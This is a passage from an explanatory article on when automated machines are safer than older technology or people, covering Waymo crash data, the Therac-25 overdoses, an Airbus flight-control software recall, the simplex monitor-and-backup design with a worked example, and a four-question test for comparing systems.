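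This evidence does not settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none, but at the human rate 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1, so a fleet no safer than people would have a one-in-three chance of recording none. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are rare. The results may not apply to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. Crash rates also exclude incidents in which a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

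### When older technology was safer

The Therac-25, which treated cancer with radiation, was newer than the machines it replaced and depended more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could aim a weak electron beam at a patient or fire a far stronger one at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient could receive around a hundred times the intended dose. Separate circuits and mechanical locks prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

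At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about 8 seconds. The software missed the change because it was still adjusting the machine's magnets, which left the machine with mismatched settings. It gave the patient an overdose, then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The operator could override the pause by pressing one key, and she had no information indicating that this was dangerous. She pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

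The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault as the Therac-25. Its fuses blew when the settings did not match, so the fault had harmed nobody and gone unnoticed. The manufacturer left this older hardware out of the Therac-25 without knowing that it had been protecting patients from the software.

A more recent case involves a newer version of existing software. On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes the event as limited, with a brief loss of height and the autopilot engaged throughout, and the rest of the flight as uneventful. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the flight diverted to Tampa and passengers were taken to hospital.

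Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that the same fault could, at worst, move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. From 29 November 2025, airlines had to replace or modify each computer that had version L104, so that it was back on version L103+ before the next passenger flight. Under the July 2026 directive, airlines may also use suitable later versions.

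Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need, and AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the number of affected aircraft at over 6,000. EASA's directive gives no fleet size and does not mention radiation, so the cause is less certain than many reports suggested. Even so, airlines could return to an earlier version at once because they still had one that worked.

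### The simplex design

Engineers can use a complex controller without depending on it for safety. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed one way to do this, the simplex design, in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions because it performs better.
2. A simple controller stands by. Engineers have verified that it can bring the machine to a safe state from a known range of situations.
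3. Many times a second, a monitor predicts the worst that the complex controller could do before the next check.
4. If the simple controller could still recover from that, the monitor does nothing. Otherwise it switches control to the simple controller immediately.
5. The simple controller makes the machine safe. Some designs later return control to the complex one.

The monitor only has to check that recovery will still be possible a moment later, not whether the complex controller is right. Auto GCAS uses a similar arrangement, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the older and better understood control rules of the 747.

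Suppose a warehouse cart is heading straight for a wall at 10 metres per second. Its complex controller can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second every second, and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the cart accelerates until the next check, covering 1.01 metres and reaching 10.2 metres per second, and then needs another 10.4 metres to stop (10.2² ÷ (2 × 5)). The monitor must therefore switch if the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away:

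switch if distance < distance covered before the next check + stopping distance after it

At 12 metres from the wall, the complex controller keeps control. If the cart holds its speed, the next check comes at 11 metres, and the monitor switches controllers. The cart needs 10 metres to stop, so it stops a metre from the wall. If the monitor had waited for one more check, the cart might not have stopped in time.

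The guarantee holds only while the monitor's figures are right. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the cart by only 4 metres per second every second, so it would need 12.5 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 3.5 metres per second. If the distance sensor read 2 metres too long, the switch would happen only when the wall was 9 metres away, and the cart would hit it almost as fast. If the complex controller uses the same sensor, this is a common-cause failure, and neither part can correct the other.

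Engineers can allow for wet floors by assuming weaker brakes, but this causes more nuisance activations. If they assume a deceleration of 3 metres per second every second, the monitor takes over more than 18 metres from the wall. The design also needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach.

Engineers can use the same structure with a learned controller, whose behaviour they cannot fully verify. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues used it for an aircraft that taxied using a neural network. Independent monitors and a verified backup kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. Dung Phan and colleagues, also in 2020, applied the idea to neural networks that steered a rover around obstacles and controlled an artificial pancreas. Their version returned control to the network after a recovery and retrained it on the actions that had triggered the switch to the backup.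 These research demonstrations show that the method can work under the conditions its designers modelled, but they do not measure how often it would fail in service.

### The cliff-edge principle

Unlike the simplex design, which assigns the rescue to a machine, many designs assign it to a person. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) argues that designers should stop doing this. Under its "cliff-edge" principle, engineers would leave a task to a person until automation can take it over completely and with perfect reliability.

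Young and Stanton make the familiar argument that people who supervise nearly reliable automation are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. They do not object to automating a small part of a task that people do without thinking, or cannot do at all, such as stability control in a car. They would also use a car's sensors to help the driver, for example by showing how quickly the car is closing on the vehicle in front instead of controlling the distance to it. They expect fully automated driving to take several decades.

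Delay also leads to deaths. Young and Stanton cite a 2017 model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such figures may not account for how automation affects the people who supervise it.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and automation available now would cut them by 10 per cent if every car had it. Waiting ten years for a better version would result in 40,000 more deaths than adopting the current one. But if drivers using the current version paid so little attention that deaths rose by 5 per cent, waiting would prevent 20,000 deaths. A safety estimate therefore has to cover the machine and its supervisor together, which a test of the machine alone cannot do.

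Robotaxis weaken the strict form of the principle. Waymo's cars are far from perfect and still rely on advice from remote staff, yet they appear to crash less than human drivers do. They avoid the problem that most worries Young and Stanton because nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. Auto GCAS, which takes over only a small part of flying, has also saved lives. Perfect reliability is too high a standard when the alternative is an imperfect human driver. A narrower rule fits this evidence better: designers should hold back automation that needs a person to intervene faster than an ordinary, inattentive person can.

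### A test for choosing the safer machine

A buyer or regulator can put four questions to the new machine and to whatever it would replace, including a person.

A system's safety record should come from the same version used in similar conditions. Even a record with no failures can be too short to show that the system is safe. If a system has had no failures in n independent uses, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a failure, it might still fail once in every 1,000.

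**Can engineers verify it?** Testing alone cannot show that failures are extremely rare. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* says that aviation standards often quote a goal of one accident in a billion hours. By the same rule of 3, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without an accident, or more than 340,000 years for one machine. The article recommends keeping backup systems as simple as possible, which also makes them easier to check by analysis.

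A machine's safety depends partly on how it fails. One that stops and gives a clear warning is usually safer than one that carries on with the wrong settings, but it also matters which protections fail at the same time. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, a fourth-generation Airbus. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection dropped out when the crew were most confused. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

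**Can people recover from the failure?** Answering this requires a trial in which ordinary users face realistic distractions and have only the controls and information that the failure would leave them. If nobody could act in time, the machine needs an automatic fallback, or the answers to the other questions must be stronger.

| | Fly-by-wire airliners | Waymo's robotaxis | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
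| Service record | Hundreds of millions of flights | 271 million miles, across changing software | A few machines; warnings spread slowly |
| Verification | Written control rules that regulators approve | Hard for learned software; relies heavily on testing and monitoring | Safety analysis left out software errors |
| Typical failure | May lose protections when sensors fail | Often stops, sometimes in the way | Overdose with an unexplained code |
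| Recovery | Trained pilots, usually with some time | Remote staff, if the car can wait | None once the beam has fired |

A weakness in one part of a design does not always rule a machine out, because another part can make up for it. A learned controller that nobody can verify may be acceptable if it has a simple backup that engineers have verified. For a hospital in 1985, the Therac-20 would have been a safer choice than the newer Therac-25. In 1987, after the sixth overdose, the Therac-25's manufacturer agreed to add independent hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the software did.
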